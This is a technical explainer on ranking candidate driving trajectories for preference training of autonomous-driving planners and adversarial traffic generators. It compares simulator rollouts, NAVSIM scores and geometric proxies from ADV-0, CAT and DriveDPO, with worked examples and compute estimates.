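# Ranking driving trajectories for preference training: simulator returns, learned reward models and cheaper proxies

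## What is being ranked, and how is agreement between rankings measured?

Preference training methods use pairs of outputs in which one is labeled as better, and train a model to make that one more likely. Developers of language models popularized the approach, using labels from people who chose between two replies to the same prompt. In automated driving, the outputs are trajectories, which specify where a vehicle will be at each moment over the next few seconds, and the label can come from a computation instead of a person. The most direct computation runs both trajectories in a driving simulator and compares the results. This is slow, so researchers also use faster estimates, such as geometric calculations on stored paths, the recorded result of a similar past drive, or a neural network's prediction of the result. A faster estimate is useful for this purpose to the extent that it ranks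 trajectories in the same order as the simulator would.

### One street, five futures

A car is driving on a two-lane street, 40 meters short of its destination, with a van slightly ahead in the next lane. The car is the ego, the vehicle whose driving software is being trained or tested. That software is a policy, a function that maps what the car senses to steering, throttle and brake commands. In a rollout, the simulator starts from this moment and the policy drives until the car arrives, crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time. The stretch of driving that a rollout covers is an episode.

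At each time step the simulator computes a reward. The one in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the paper behind a training method called ADV-0, adds up the meters gained along the route, a small bonus for speed and 10 points for reaching the destination, and subtracts 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road. The sum of rewards over the episode is the return. (In training, later rewards usually count for slightly less. The arithmetic below ignores that discount and the speed bonus.)

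Now give the van five possible futures, the candidate trajectories, with invented returns for the ego:

- A: the van cuts in and brakes. The ego hits it after 22 meters, for a return of 22 − 10 = 12.
- B: the van cuts in close and keeps rolling. The ego brakes hard and has covered only 30 meters when time runs out, for a return of 30.
- C: the van straddles the lane line for a while. The ego hangs back and gets 34 meters.
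- D: the van merges late. The ego slows and ends up a meter short, at 39.
- E: the van stays in its lane. The ego arrives, for 40 + 10 = 50.

An oracle rollout runs the current policy against one specific candidate, and the resulting return is the candidate's true return. "True" here means only that the return is measured in the simulator; whether the simulator matches the road is a separate question. A policy under training also acts partly at random, so a second rollout of the same scene can give a somewhat different return, and the quantity of interest is strictly the average over rollouts.

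A true return depends on both the candidate and the ego's policy. If the ego learns to leave a gap when a van edges toward its lane, candidate A's return might rise from 12 to 45 even though the van's path stays the same, and the ranking of the five candidates would change. Labels therefore become outdated, and ADV-0 refreshes them as the ego improves.

### Two settings with opposite signs

In the adversarial setting, the candidates are trajectories for another vehicle, here the van, and the aim is to build hard training scenes. Recorded traffic is mostly uneventful, so a policy trained only on recordings seldom meets an aggressive cut-in. The ADV-0 paper models the problem as a zero-sum game. A generator proposes trajectories for the other vehicle, the ego tries to raise its own return, and the generator's score is the negative of that return. Trajectories that give the ego a lower return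 rank higher, so the order of the five candidates is A, B, C, D, E. A penalty for departing from a model of ordinary traffic keeps the van's behavior plausible.

Earlier methods often scored such candidates only by the probability of a collision. The paper argues that the ego trains on a broader reward, so an attacker that optimizes only for collisions misses scenes in which the ego stalls at an intersection or drifts off its path. With candidate B, for example, nobody crashes, but the ego still scores 20 points lower than with E.

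In the other setting, the candidates are the ego vehicle's own plans, and the higher score wins. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a network that assigns a probability to each of 8,192 stock trajectories, obtained by clustering human drives. For each scene, they sample 1,024 of these trajectories and score them with the NAVSIM benchmark's Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS). PDMS is a rule-based number between 0 and 1 that covers collisions, road boundaries, progress, time to collision and comfort. The preferred plan in each pair has the best combination of PDMS and closeness to what the human driver did.

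By default, Shang and colleagues choose as the loser the plan closest to the human path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so that it looks human but is unsafe. They judged pairs that use the worst plan as the loser too simple to be of much use. A method can therefore depend heavily on the ranking in some regions (here the top of the list and around the 0.3 threshold) and hardly at all elsewhere.

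The ADV-0 paper covers both settings. It ranks the other vehicle's candidate trajectories, and it also fine-tunes two existing planners by scoring each planner's own candidates over a two-second horizon. A controller then follows the highest-scoring candidate for one second, until the next re-planning step.

Flipping the sign converts one ranking convention into the other, but the two require different predictions. To rank a candidate path for the van, an estimator takes that path as given and predicts how the ego will respond, while to rank a plan for the ego, it takes the ego's intended path as given and predicts what everyone else will do. An estimator that does well on one may not be reliable on the other.

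### From scores to a training loss

A preference pair consists of two candidates from the same scene, a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. Five candidates make ten possible pairs. To connect scores with pairs, most methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and also serves to rate chess players. Let $r(y)$ be a candidate's score, signed so that higher is better (minus the ego's return in the adversarial setting). The probability that $a$ beats $b$ is then

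$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the result, because it depends only on the gap.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this model into a loss that trains a generator directly on pairs. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, starts from a common goal: produce outputs with high scores while staying close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the generator as it was before preference training. A number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method penalizes departures from the reference. For a scene $x$, the ideal generator for that goal has a closed form,

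$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ sums over every possible output so that the probabilities add to one. For trajectories or text that sum is out of reach. But solving the equation for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

and the last term is the same for every candidate in the scene. Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from the other, so $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains needs only probabilities, from the generator $\pi$ in training and from the reference. Let $s(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised a candidate's log-probability, times $\beta$:

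$$s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss for one pair is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big),$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs.

If training starts with the generator equal to the reference, $s$ is zero for every candidate and every pair has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the generator then doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.63 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value in *DriveDPO*. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and Rafailov and colleagues show that these changes are larger for pairs that the generator currently orders the wrong way round.

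Rafailov and colleagues prove that two scoring functions imply the same preferences and the same ideal generator if their difference depends only on the scene. Because this difference cancels, an estimator that replaces the simulator can overstate every return at a busy junction by the same 15 points without changing the preferences or the ideal generator.

Bradley-Terry uses the size of the gap between two scores, but the label that enters the loss records only its sign. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) explains that, under the model, a candidate that wins more than half the time must have the higher score. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points to a limitation: the model gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. In the street scene, "A over B" (18 points apart) and "B over C" (4 points apart) enter the loss as the same kind of label.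 ADV-0 roughly corrects for this by discarding pairs whose estimated returns lie within a set margin of each other, along with pairs whose paths nearly coincide.

Some methods use the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. The ADV-0 paper trains its planners with group relative policy optimization, which subtracts the group's average score from each candidate's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. An error that is the same for every candidate still cancels, but one that stretches some gaps and shrinks others does not, even if it leaves the order unchanged.

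The ADV-0 paper argues that, for pairwise training, ranking candidates correctly matters more than estimating their returns accurately. It requires that whenever candidate $a$ has a lower true return than candidate $b$, the estimate for $a$ is also lower on average. Estimators that use little compute are unlikely to meet this condition for every pair, so we need to measure how far they fall short.

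### Five measures of agreement

Here are the same five candidates in the adversarial setting, with two invented estimators. Ranks are in parentheses, with 1 as the lowest return.

| Candidate | True return | Estimator P | Estimator Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 (1) | 28 (2) | 15 (1) |
| B | 30 (2) | 20 (1) | 42 (4) |
| C | 34 (3) | 35 (3) | 37 (3) |
| D | 39 (4) | 41 (4) | 33 (2) |
| E | 50 (5) | 50 (5) | 48 (5) |

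Estimator P works as if the ego never reacts. It predicts a crash with B after 30 meters (30 − 10 = 20), but the policy brakes in time when it is run.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines Spearman correlation as the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties, this reduces to $\rho = 1 - 6\sum d^2 / \big(n(n^2-1)\big)$, where $d$ is the difference between a candidate's two ranks and $n$ is the number of candidates. P swaps A and B, so $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.90$. Q swaps B and D, which lie two places apart, so $\sum d^2 = 8$ and $\rho = 0.60$.

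Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the estimator orders as the oracle does. P orders nine of the ten pairs correctly and scores 0.90. Q reverses B–C, B–D and C–D and scores 0.70. The ADV-0 paper counts only pairs whose true returns differ by more than 5, which is sensible because near-ties provide little information. That rule removes B–C (4 apart) and C–D (exactly 5 apart), and P and Q both score 7/8 on the remaining eight pairs. A reported pairwise accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs were counted.

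Top-1 agreement is the share of scenes in which the estimator and the oracle rank the same trajectory first. In this example, Q matches the oracle's first choice, A, but P ranks B first.

Recall in the top four measures whether the oracle's top-ranked candidate is among the estimator's top four. Both estimators pass, but this is easy with five candidates, since a random order would pass four times in five. ADV-0 draws 32 candidates per scene, so a random order would pass one time in eight.

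Regret measures how far the estimator's choice falls short of the best available choice, in true return. In the adversarial setting, it is the true return of the selected candidate minus the lowest true return available: 30 − 12 = 18 for P and 0 for Q. (For the ego's own plans, it is the highest true return minus that of the selected plan.) Picking one of the five candidates at random would give an average regret of 21. P's regret is therefore only slightly lower than that of a random pick, despite its correlation of 0.90, whereas Q finds the hardest scene with a correlation of 0.60.

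The problem in this contrived example is familiar from offline reinforcement learning, where researchers rank trained policies from recorded data before deciding which to run. An appendix to *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (2021) uses a similar constructed case to warn against relying on Spearman correlation to select the best policy. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with healthcare, accepts that estimates need not match true values if they correlate well with them, but it reports regret as well as correlation because regret ultimately shows how well the selection works. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes ordinal measures, which use only positions in the list, from cardinal ones such as regret, which also count the size of the loss from a mistake, and P's one mistake is small by ordinal measures but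 large by cardinal ones.

Which measure matters most depends on how the ranking is used. Preference training draws pairs from across the list, so pairwise accuracy and Spearman correlation describe its labels fairly well. Choosing a single trajectory for the ego to face, or a single plan to drive, depends on the top of the list, so top-1 agreement and regret are more informative. ADV-0 uses the same estimates for both preference training and selection, and its geometric estimator scores differently on the measures suited to each, with a correlation of 0.77 and a top-1 agreement of 0.61.

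Pooling candidates from different scenes can also inflate the correlation between estimated and true returns. A preference pair always comes from one scene, so the relevant correlation is within scenes. Suppose an estimator gives every candidate on an empty road a 50 and every candidate at a crowded junction a 20. If the true returns cluster around those values, the pooled correlation is high, but the estimator cannot label any preference pair because both candidates have the same score.

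## How does a simulator produce preference labels, and what does that cost?

The ADV-0 paper runs its oracle rollouts in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator that can load recorded traffic. The nine-second scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large collection of recorded city driving.

### One oracle rollout

A rollout has four steps:

1. MetaDrive rebuilds the road from the recording and puts every vehicle at its recorded starting position.
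2. It replaces one vehicle's recorded path with the candidate. The other vehicles replay their recordings.
3. Ten times per second, the ego's policy receives its own speed and heading, the direction of its route and 30 simulated laser readings that reach out to 50 meters. It returns steering, throttle and brake commands, and the physics engine moves the car.
4. The simulator adds up the rewards until the episode ends, after at most nine seconds, or 90 steps.

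Only the ego reacts in this procedure. The van follows its candidate path even if a human driver in its place would have braked.

In symbols, ADV-0's reward at step $t$ is

$$R_t = (d_t - d_{t-1}) + 0.1\,v_t + 10\,[\text{arrived}] - 10\,[\text{collision}] - 10\,[\text{off road}],$$

where $d_t$ is the distance covered along the route, $v_t$ is the speed, and each bracket is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. The paper calls the speed term small, but that depends on the unit, which it leaves open. A car traveling at $v$ meters per second covers $0.1v$ meters in a tenth of a second, so with speed in meters per second the speed term would pay as much as progress does. A crash would then weigh half as much relative to distance.

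Discounting also matters more than it may seem. ADV-0's training objective multiplies each reward by $0.99^t$, and at ten steps per second a crash after eight seconds costs about 4.5 points instead of 10. Suppose the ego drives steadily for 40 meters and crashes after eight seconds in one scene, and crawls 32 meters over the full nine seconds in another. Leaving out the speed term, the plain sums are 30 and 32, so the crash is the harder scene for the ego. The discounted sums are about 23 and 21, which reverses the label. (ADV-0's margin of 5 points would discard this pair either way.)

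Preference labels are also noisy because a policy in training acts partly at random. The same candidate can lead to a crash in one rollout and a near miss in the next. One of the training algorithms in the ADV-0 paper relies on this variation. It runs six episodes from the same starting state and learns from the differences between them.

Suppose the ego hits the van in 70% of rollouts against candidate A and 20% against candidate B, and its return is 12 after a crash and 30 otherwise. Its expected return is 17.4 against A and 26.4 against B, so A should win the adversarial comparison. With a single rollout of each, the return is lower against A 56% of the time, lower against B 6% of the time, and equal the remaining 38% of the time, which gives no label. Averaging six rollouts per candidate gives the right order about 95% of the time but requires six times as much simulation.

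The "oracle" in published comparisons can contain this noise too. The ADV-0 paper tests its estimators on 32 candidates in each of 20 scenes, at four stages of training and with five random seeds. That makes 12,800 combinations, and the paper reports 12,800 rollouts, or one per candidate. Unless the policy was deterministic in that test, even a perfect estimate of the expected return would not have fully matched the oracle.

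### A simulator score with fixed traffic

NAVSIM, the benchmark behind *DriveDPO*'s labels, avoids the noise by simulating much less. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced it, explains that the planner receives one moment of a real recording and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A standard controller then steers a simple model of the car along that path, updating ten times per second, while all other traffic follows the recording. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes this as closed-loop simulation, presumably because the controller keeps correcting its steering, but the planner never receives the results of its plan or gets a chance to revise it.

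The resulting score is the PDMS:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

All five subscores lie between 0 and 1:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and 0.5 if it hits a static object. Some collisions don't count, for instance when another vehicle runs into the ego while it is standing still.
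- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the ego leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) compares the distance covered with a safe upper limit, which NAVSIM estimates by running a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed on the same scene.
- TTC (time to collision) falls to 0 if, at any step, the ego would soon hit something by holding its speed and heading.
- C (comfort) checks acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, against fixed limits.

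According to *SparseDriveV2* (2026), the extended version, EPDMS, adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multiplied terms and adds lane keeping and a second comfort measure to the average.

Because NC and DAC multiply the other terms in PDMS, no amount of progress can make up for a crash. In MetaDrive, it can. Again leaving out the speed term, an ego that covers 45 meters and then crashes gets 35 points, which beats one that safely covers 30 meters. PDMS gives the crash a 0. The two simulators can therefore label the same pair of outcomes in opposite ways even when both are working correctly.

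The weights in the average also create some odd ties. A plan that makes no progress but keeps its distance scores 7/12, or 0.58, and so does a plan that makes full progress while driving dangerously close to the car in front. PDMS also can't rank two plans that both hit another vehicle, because every such plan scores 0, whether it crashes at once or at the last moment.

The formula applies to one scene at a time. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to averages over a dataset. For example, putting the published average subscores for *DriveDPO* into the formula gives 88.2, but its actual average PDMS is 90.0. The two differ because failures tend to occur together. A plan that crashes also gets no credit for progress, and using the averages counts that loss twice.

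*BLUE* (2026) notes that NAVSIM's evaluation is deterministic, so a given plan in a given scene always gets the same score. The score also doesn't depend on which policy proposed the plan. This is a large practical advantage over the adversarial setting, where every improvement in the ego can change the true returns. Shang and colleagues need scores for 8,192 stock trajectories in each of about 103,000 training scenes, which is about 844 million evaluations by our arithmetic. But each evaluation takes only 40 steps of a simple vehicle model, with no neural network, and the scores remain valid throughout training.

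Whether a high PDMS predicts good driving when other vehicles react is a separate matter.

### Turning scores into labels

ADV-0's 32 candidates per scene could form 496 pairs, but ADV-0 is set to eight pairs per scene, and about four remain after it removes near-ties and near-duplicates.

To weigh PDMS against resemblance to the human driver, Shang and colleagues first turn each trajectory's distance from the human path into a similarity, $\text{Sim}$, which falls exponentially with distance and sums to 1 over all trajectories. The winner is the sampled trajectory with the highest value of

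$$0.1 \log \text{Sim} + 1.0 \log \text{PDMS}.$$

The logarithm makes the total minus infinity when PDMS is 0, so a plan that hits another vehicle always ranks below a safe one. Among safe plans, PDMS outweighs fairly large differences in distance from the human path. A plan with a PDMS of 0.9 beats one with 0.5 unless it is about two meters further from that path at each of the trajectory's eight points.

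A plan must have a PDMS below 0.3 to be labelled a loser. A plan that avoids collisions, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision scores at least 5/12, or 0.42, however slow or uncomfortable it is, so it can't be a loser. The planner therefore learns much more from the pairs about danger than about timidity.

The planner in *DriveDPO* reaches a PDMS of 88.8 before preference training. Pairing the best plan with the worst raises this to 89.3. Choosing an unsafe loser close to the winner gives 89.7, and choosing an unsafe loser close to the human path gives 90.0. The simulator scores are the same in all three cases, so changing how the loser is chosen adds up to 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 from introducing best-worst pairs. The results have no error bars, and the gap between 89.7 and 90.0 may not mean much.

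A pair uses two trajectories and ignores the rest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, label trajectories individually instead. They use Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), named after the psychologists who described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For each scene, they keep the quarter of the candidates closest to the human path and compute a reward,

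$$R = 0.1 \log S_{\text{im}} + 0.5 \log \text{NC} + 0.5 \log \text{DAC} + \log \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12},$$

where $S_{\text{im}}$ measures similarity to human driving. Trajectories with $R$ above −0.6 are good, those below −1.0 are bad, and those in between serve as the reference point. For a plan with no collision or road departure, and leaving aside the similarity term, the two thresholds correspond to weighted averages of 0.55 and 0.37.

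The loss uses the same quantity $s(y)$ as DPO, the amount by which training has raised a trajectory's log-probability, times $\beta$. With $\bar{s}$ as the average of $s$ over the in-between group, and apart from a weight for each group, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{good}} = 1 - \sigma\big(s(y) - \bar{s}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{bad}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\bar{s} - s(y)\big).$$

Training thus makes good trajectories more likely relative to mediocre ones, and bad ones less likely, without pairing good trajectories with bad ones.

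This fine-tuning raised PDMS from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues combined KTO with a second loss that trains on the rewards directly. Replacing that second loss with one based on the separate subscores gave 89.0. They don't report results for KTO alone or the reward loss alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the unpaired labels.

Unpaired labels also require a better-calibrated scorer. An error that shifts every score in a scene equally doesn't change the order within any pair, but it can move trajectories across a fixed threshold. If an estimator halved the weighted average of every plan in a scene, the order would stay the same, but each $R$ would drop by 0.69 and even a flawless plan would fall out of the good group. A low-compute substitute that ranks well but is poorly calibrated is therefore safer to use with pairs.

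Labels can also cover a whole list. In *Improving Consistency in Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Through Preference Optimization*, Azevedo, Achaji and colleagues rank several predictions of how all the vehicles in a scene will move. Their loss extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by multiplying the probability of picking the best prediction from the full list by the probability of picking the next best from those that remain, and so on. They rank the predictions by the distance between predicted and recorded endpoints, plus a penalty for vehicles that come too close together. This requires no simulator, because the task is to predict what happened in the recording, not how a policy would respond to something new. They leave out collision-free scenes in which all the predictions score about the same, since the order there would be arbitrary.

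### Counting the rollouts

The ADV-0 paper describes full rollouts of every candidate as computationally prohibitive. We roughly check this below with our own arithmetic, using the paper's settings for an ego trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The ego collects 4,096 steps of driving before each update. After every five ego updates, ADV-0 updates the adversary in five passes over 32 scenes with 32 candidates each.

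| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per adversary update | 5 × 32 × 32 | 5,120 |
| Simulator steps per adversary update | 5,120 × 90 | 460,800 |
| Ego training steps between adversary updates | 5 × 4,096 | 20,480 |
| Adversary updates in 1 million ego steps | 1,000,000 / 20,480 | 48 |
| Simulator steps for all labels | 48 × 460,800 | about 22 million |

One adversary update would take up to 461,000 simulator steps, nearly half as many as the ego's entire 1-million-step training run. Over the whole run, labeling would take about 22 times as much simulated driving as the training it supports. The 12,800 rollouts in the paper's test of its estimators would be enough for two and a half adversary updates.

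These are upper limits, since episodes that end in an early crash have fewer than 90 steps. Eight pairs involve at most 16 candidates, so choosing the pairs before running the simulator would at least halve the number of rollouts. But averaging six rollouts per candidate to reduce noise would multiply that number by six.

ADV-0 uses the estimates for selection as well as for labeling. Before a training episode, it scores 32 candidates to decide which one the ego will face. Scoring them with oracle rollouts would require 32 simulated episodes for each training episode, or up to 32 million further steps.

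The measured training times are much lower because the measured runs avoid these rollouts. Training for 1 million steps on two NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics cards took 4.0 hours with CAT, an earlier method that picks the candidates most likely to cause a collision. ADV-0 took 4.5 hours without preference training of the adversary and 5.9 hours with it. Both ADV-0 runs estimate returns with a geometric proxy, so the additional 1.4 hours are spent generating candidates, scoring them with the proxy and updating the generator.

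At CAT's rate of 250,000 steps per hour, the 22 million steps for oracle labels would take about 88 hours. The actual time is probably shorter, because CAT's rate includes the time spent training the ego, and rollouts of different candidates can run in parallel on more hardware. A research group can run this much simulation, since the ADV-0 paper includes a version trained with oracle labels, for comparison with labels that take less compute.

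## How can geometry or past drives replace a new simulation?

Oracle labels are slow to produce because the simulator must run the ego's policy against every candidate. Two substitutes reuse drives the ego has already completed. The geometric proxy, ADV-0's default, checks whether a new candidate would have hit the ego on its recent drives through the same scene. Experience retrieval looks up the return from a similar past drive.

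### Laying a candidate over stored drives

For each scene, ADV-0 keeps the ego's last five drives in a history buffer, as lists of positions and headings a tenth of a second apart. To score a candidate path for the van, the proxy steps through the candidate and one stored drive together. At each time step, it does three things:

1. It places a rectangle of the right length, width and heading at each vehicle's position. If the rectangles overlap, it subtracts 10 points and stops.
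2. It measures how far the ego has come along its reference lane and how far it is to the side of that lane. Beyond 95% of the route, it adds 10 points and stops. More than 10 meters to the side, it subtracts 10 points and stops.
3. Otherwise, it adds the meters gained since the previous step.

It does the same for the other stored drives and averages the totals. For a candidate $c$ and $N$ stored drives, the estimated return is

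$$\hat{J}(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T_{cj}} (d_{j,t} - d_{j,t-1}) + 10\,[\text{arrived}] - 10\,[\text{collision}] - 10\,[\text{off road}]\Big),$$

where $d_{j,t}$ is the ego's distance along the route at step $t$ of drive $j$, and $T_{cj}$ is the step at which the calculation stops.

The overlap test uses the separating axis theorem: two convex shapes are apart exactly when their projections along some direction leave a gap. For two rectangles, the test only has to check the directions of their sides, of which there are at most four. The distance between centers alone can't determine whether two cars collide. Suppose two cars, each 4.8 meters long and 2 meters wide, are driving side by side with their centers 2.5 meters apart. Measured across the road, each extends 1 meter from its center, which leaves a gap of half a meter, so they don't touch. If one car were behind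 the other at the same distance between centers, there would be no gap in either direction and the test would detect a collision.

Now take the five candidates for the van from the street scene, and suppose that the ego arrived on all five stored drives. On a 40-meter route the proxy counts 38 meters as arrival, so a drive without contact is worth 38 + 10 = 48. Say candidate A overlaps four of the stored drives after 22 meters, B overlaps two of them after 30 meters, and the rest overlap none. The estimates are then

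- A: (4 × 12 + 48) / 5 = 19.2
- B: (2 × 20 + 3 × 48) / 5 = 36.8
- C, D and E: 48 each.

C, D and E tie because the ego's progress comes entirely from the stored drive, so a candidate can change only the point at which the sum stops. Two candidates that never touch a stored path get exactly the same estimate, even if one would make the real ego hang back and lose 16 points, as C does compared with E. The rule about leaving the road doesn't separate them either, because a stored drive that strays too far does so for every candidate that hasn't already hit it. The rule's 10-meter limit is also generous compared with MetaDrive's default for recorded scenes, which is 4 meters from the reference path.

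This doesn't fit well with ADV-0's argument that an attacker should look beyond collisions. The proxy can detect a stall or a detour only indirectly, when a candidate that would make the ego brake or swerve also crosses one of the ego's past paths. That probably happens often, since the ego has good reason to brake when a van crosses its usual path.

### What the history buffer contains

Each scene has its own buffer because scenes have different maps and coordinates, so a drive from one would be meaningless in another. If the ego hasn't yet driven a scene, ADV-0 runs the current policy there once, with the recorded traffic and no attack, and stores the result. For the ADV-0 paper's 400 training scenes, these warm-up drives take at most 36,000 simulator steps, compared with about 22 million for oracle labels.

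Later drives come from training, so they need no extra simulation. Each time the ego faces an attack in a scene, the new drive enters the buffer, replacing the oldest once the buffer holds five. The buffer's contents gradually shift from ordinary to defensive driving.

The stored drives can still be fairly old. A run of 1 million steps contains about 11,000 full-length episodes, or 28 per scene. If all scenes come up equally often, a scene's five stored drives span about 180,000 training steps, during which ADV-0 updates the adversary about nine times. The proxy therefore lags behind the current policy.

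Training drives can also be incomplete, since an episode ends when the ego crashes. A drive that ended after three seconds contains no positions for the remaining six, and the paper doesn't explain how the proxy handles the missing part. If the proxy counts only the recorded three seconds, a candidate that would have hit the ego after five seconds looks harmless on that drive.

The proxy's running time is $O(MKNT)$, so it grows in proportion to the number of scenes $M$, candidates per scene $K$, stored drives $N$ and time steps $T$. One pass over 32 scenes with 32 candidates each, five drives and 90 steps takes up to 460,800 overlap tests, and an adversary update of five passes takes up to 2.3 million. This is five times as many time steps as oracle rollouts would need, because the proxy compares each candidate with five drives. But each test is simple arithmetic on known positions, so a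 graphics card can run large numbers of them at once. A simulator has to compute the steps of an episode in order, and at each step also produce the laser readings, run the policy and update the physics.

### The collision score in CAT

ADV-0 compares candidates with stored drives, an idea it took from closed-loop adversarial training (*CAT*; Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). CAT was designed to generate attacks while the policy was training, so it had to be fast. With five stored drives, it took 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with about two and a half minutes for STRIVE, a leading generator at the time.

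CAT starts with 32 candidates from DenseTNT, a network that predicts where vehicles will go and assigns a probability to each prediction. It scores them by

$$\text{score}(c) = P(c)\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j \times 0.99^{\,k_{cj}},$$

where $P(c)$ is DenseTNT's probability for the candidate, $P_j$ is the probability of the ego's actions on stored drive $j$, and $k_{cj}$ is the first time step at which the two vehicles overlap. A drive without overlap adds nothing. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the attack.

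The factor 0.99 reflects growing uncertainty about the predicted traffic. A collision after two seconds has a weight of 0.82, and one after eight seconds has a weight of 0.45. Because the score also includes the candidate's own probability, a likely path that leads to a late collision can outscore an unlikely one that leads to an early collision. With a single stored drive, for example, a path with probability 0.20 that leads to a collision after eight seconds scores 0.090, while a path with probability 0.10 that leads to one after two seconds scores 0.082. ADV-0 handles plausibility separately, by penalizing departures from ordinary traffic.

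The weights $P_j$ are a questionable part of the formula. Each is the product of the probabilities of all the actions in a drive. If each action in one drive is 10% more probable than the corresponding action in another, the first drive's weight is about 2,000 times as large after 80 steps. One drive can therefore account for nearly all of the sum over five drives. ADV-0 avoids this by using a plain average.

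Zhang and colleagues prove that minimizing the ego's return is equivalent to maximizing the probability of a collision. The proof assumes that the ego always heads for its destination, so its progress reaches the maximum unless it collides. ADV-0 objects to this assumption because an ego that brakes for the van and runs out of time loses a lot of return without colliding. ADV-0's proxy keeps CAT's stored drives and overlap test but replaces the collision score with an estimated return, in which a crash loses the ego 10 points plus whatever it would still have gained on that drive.

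CAT also provides evidence that the stored drives should be recent. Zhang and colleagues compared attacks aimed at the ego's own latest drives with attacks prepared before training against the human driver's recorded path:

| Attacks during training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 43.3% |
| Against the human's path | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Against the ego's latest drives | 13.4% | 28.2% |

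Policies that trained on the same kind of attack have an advantage in the last column, but recent drives also gave the lowest crash rate in ordinary recorded traffic.

A later objection to collision scores is that they can favor unavoidable crashes. Mei, Nie and colleagues, in *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), found that about 4% of the scenes from their pretrained generator had no solution. They used preference training to steer it toward dangerous but solvable scenes, which cut the share to 0.13%. A more accurate ranking would not fix this problem, because an unavoidable crash also has a low true return and oracle labels would favor it too.

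### Stored drives don't react

A stored drive follows the same path whatever the van does, so if the van cuts in, the proxy counts a crash even when the real ego would brake in time.

Both papers tested generated attacks on three egos. One replays a human driver's recorded path, so it doesn't react. The two that react are a rule-based driver, which adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, and a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each ego collided.

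| Traffic | Replayed path | Rule-based driver | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tests by Zhang and colleagues* | | | |
| Recorded, no attack | 0% | 34% | 14% |
| CAT, one stored drive | 91% | 71% | 62% |
| CAT, five stored drives | 91% | 86% | 69% |
| *Tests in the ADV-0 paper* | | | |
| Recorded, no attack | – | 19% | 17% |
| CAT | 90% | 43% | 37% |
| ADV-0 | 91% | 46% | 41% |

Geometry finds a collision in about nine out of ten scenes when the ego's path is known in advance. The rate falls when the ego can react, by roughly half or more in the ADV-0 paper's tests, and some of the remaining collisions would have happened without any attack. Results in both papers suggest that geometry overestimates collisions with a reacting ego, but the size of this bias is uncertain. The papers report considerably different success rates for CAT against reacting egos, perhaps because they used different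 policies and procedures.

Counting too many crashes can distort the ranking because the error is larger for cut-ins that leave the ego time to brake. In the street scene, the proxy predicts crashes for both A and B, but the real ego crashes only with A. If B had overlapped more of the stored drives than A did, the proxy would have ranked B as more harmful.

The proxy can also make the opposite error and miss a crash. Suppose the ego clears a junction just before the van arrives in its stored drives. The real ego might see the van approaching, brake, and end up in the van's path, but the stored paths would still show no contact.

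Storing several drives helps somewhat, because drives from training include the ego's reactions to earlier attacks. In CAT's tests, storing five drives instead of one raised the collision rate from 71% to 86% for the rule-based driver and from 62% to 69% for the trained policy. The rate stayed at 91% for the replayed path, as expected if the extra drives help by recording reactions.

But the stored drives are reactions to other candidates. For example, a drive in which the ego braked for a cut-in also counts toward the estimate for candidate E, where the van stays in its lane and the ego has no reason to brake. CAT's derivation includes the probability of the ego's path given the other vehicle's path. Its algorithm replaces this probability with the weight $P_j$, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't depend on the other vehicle's path.

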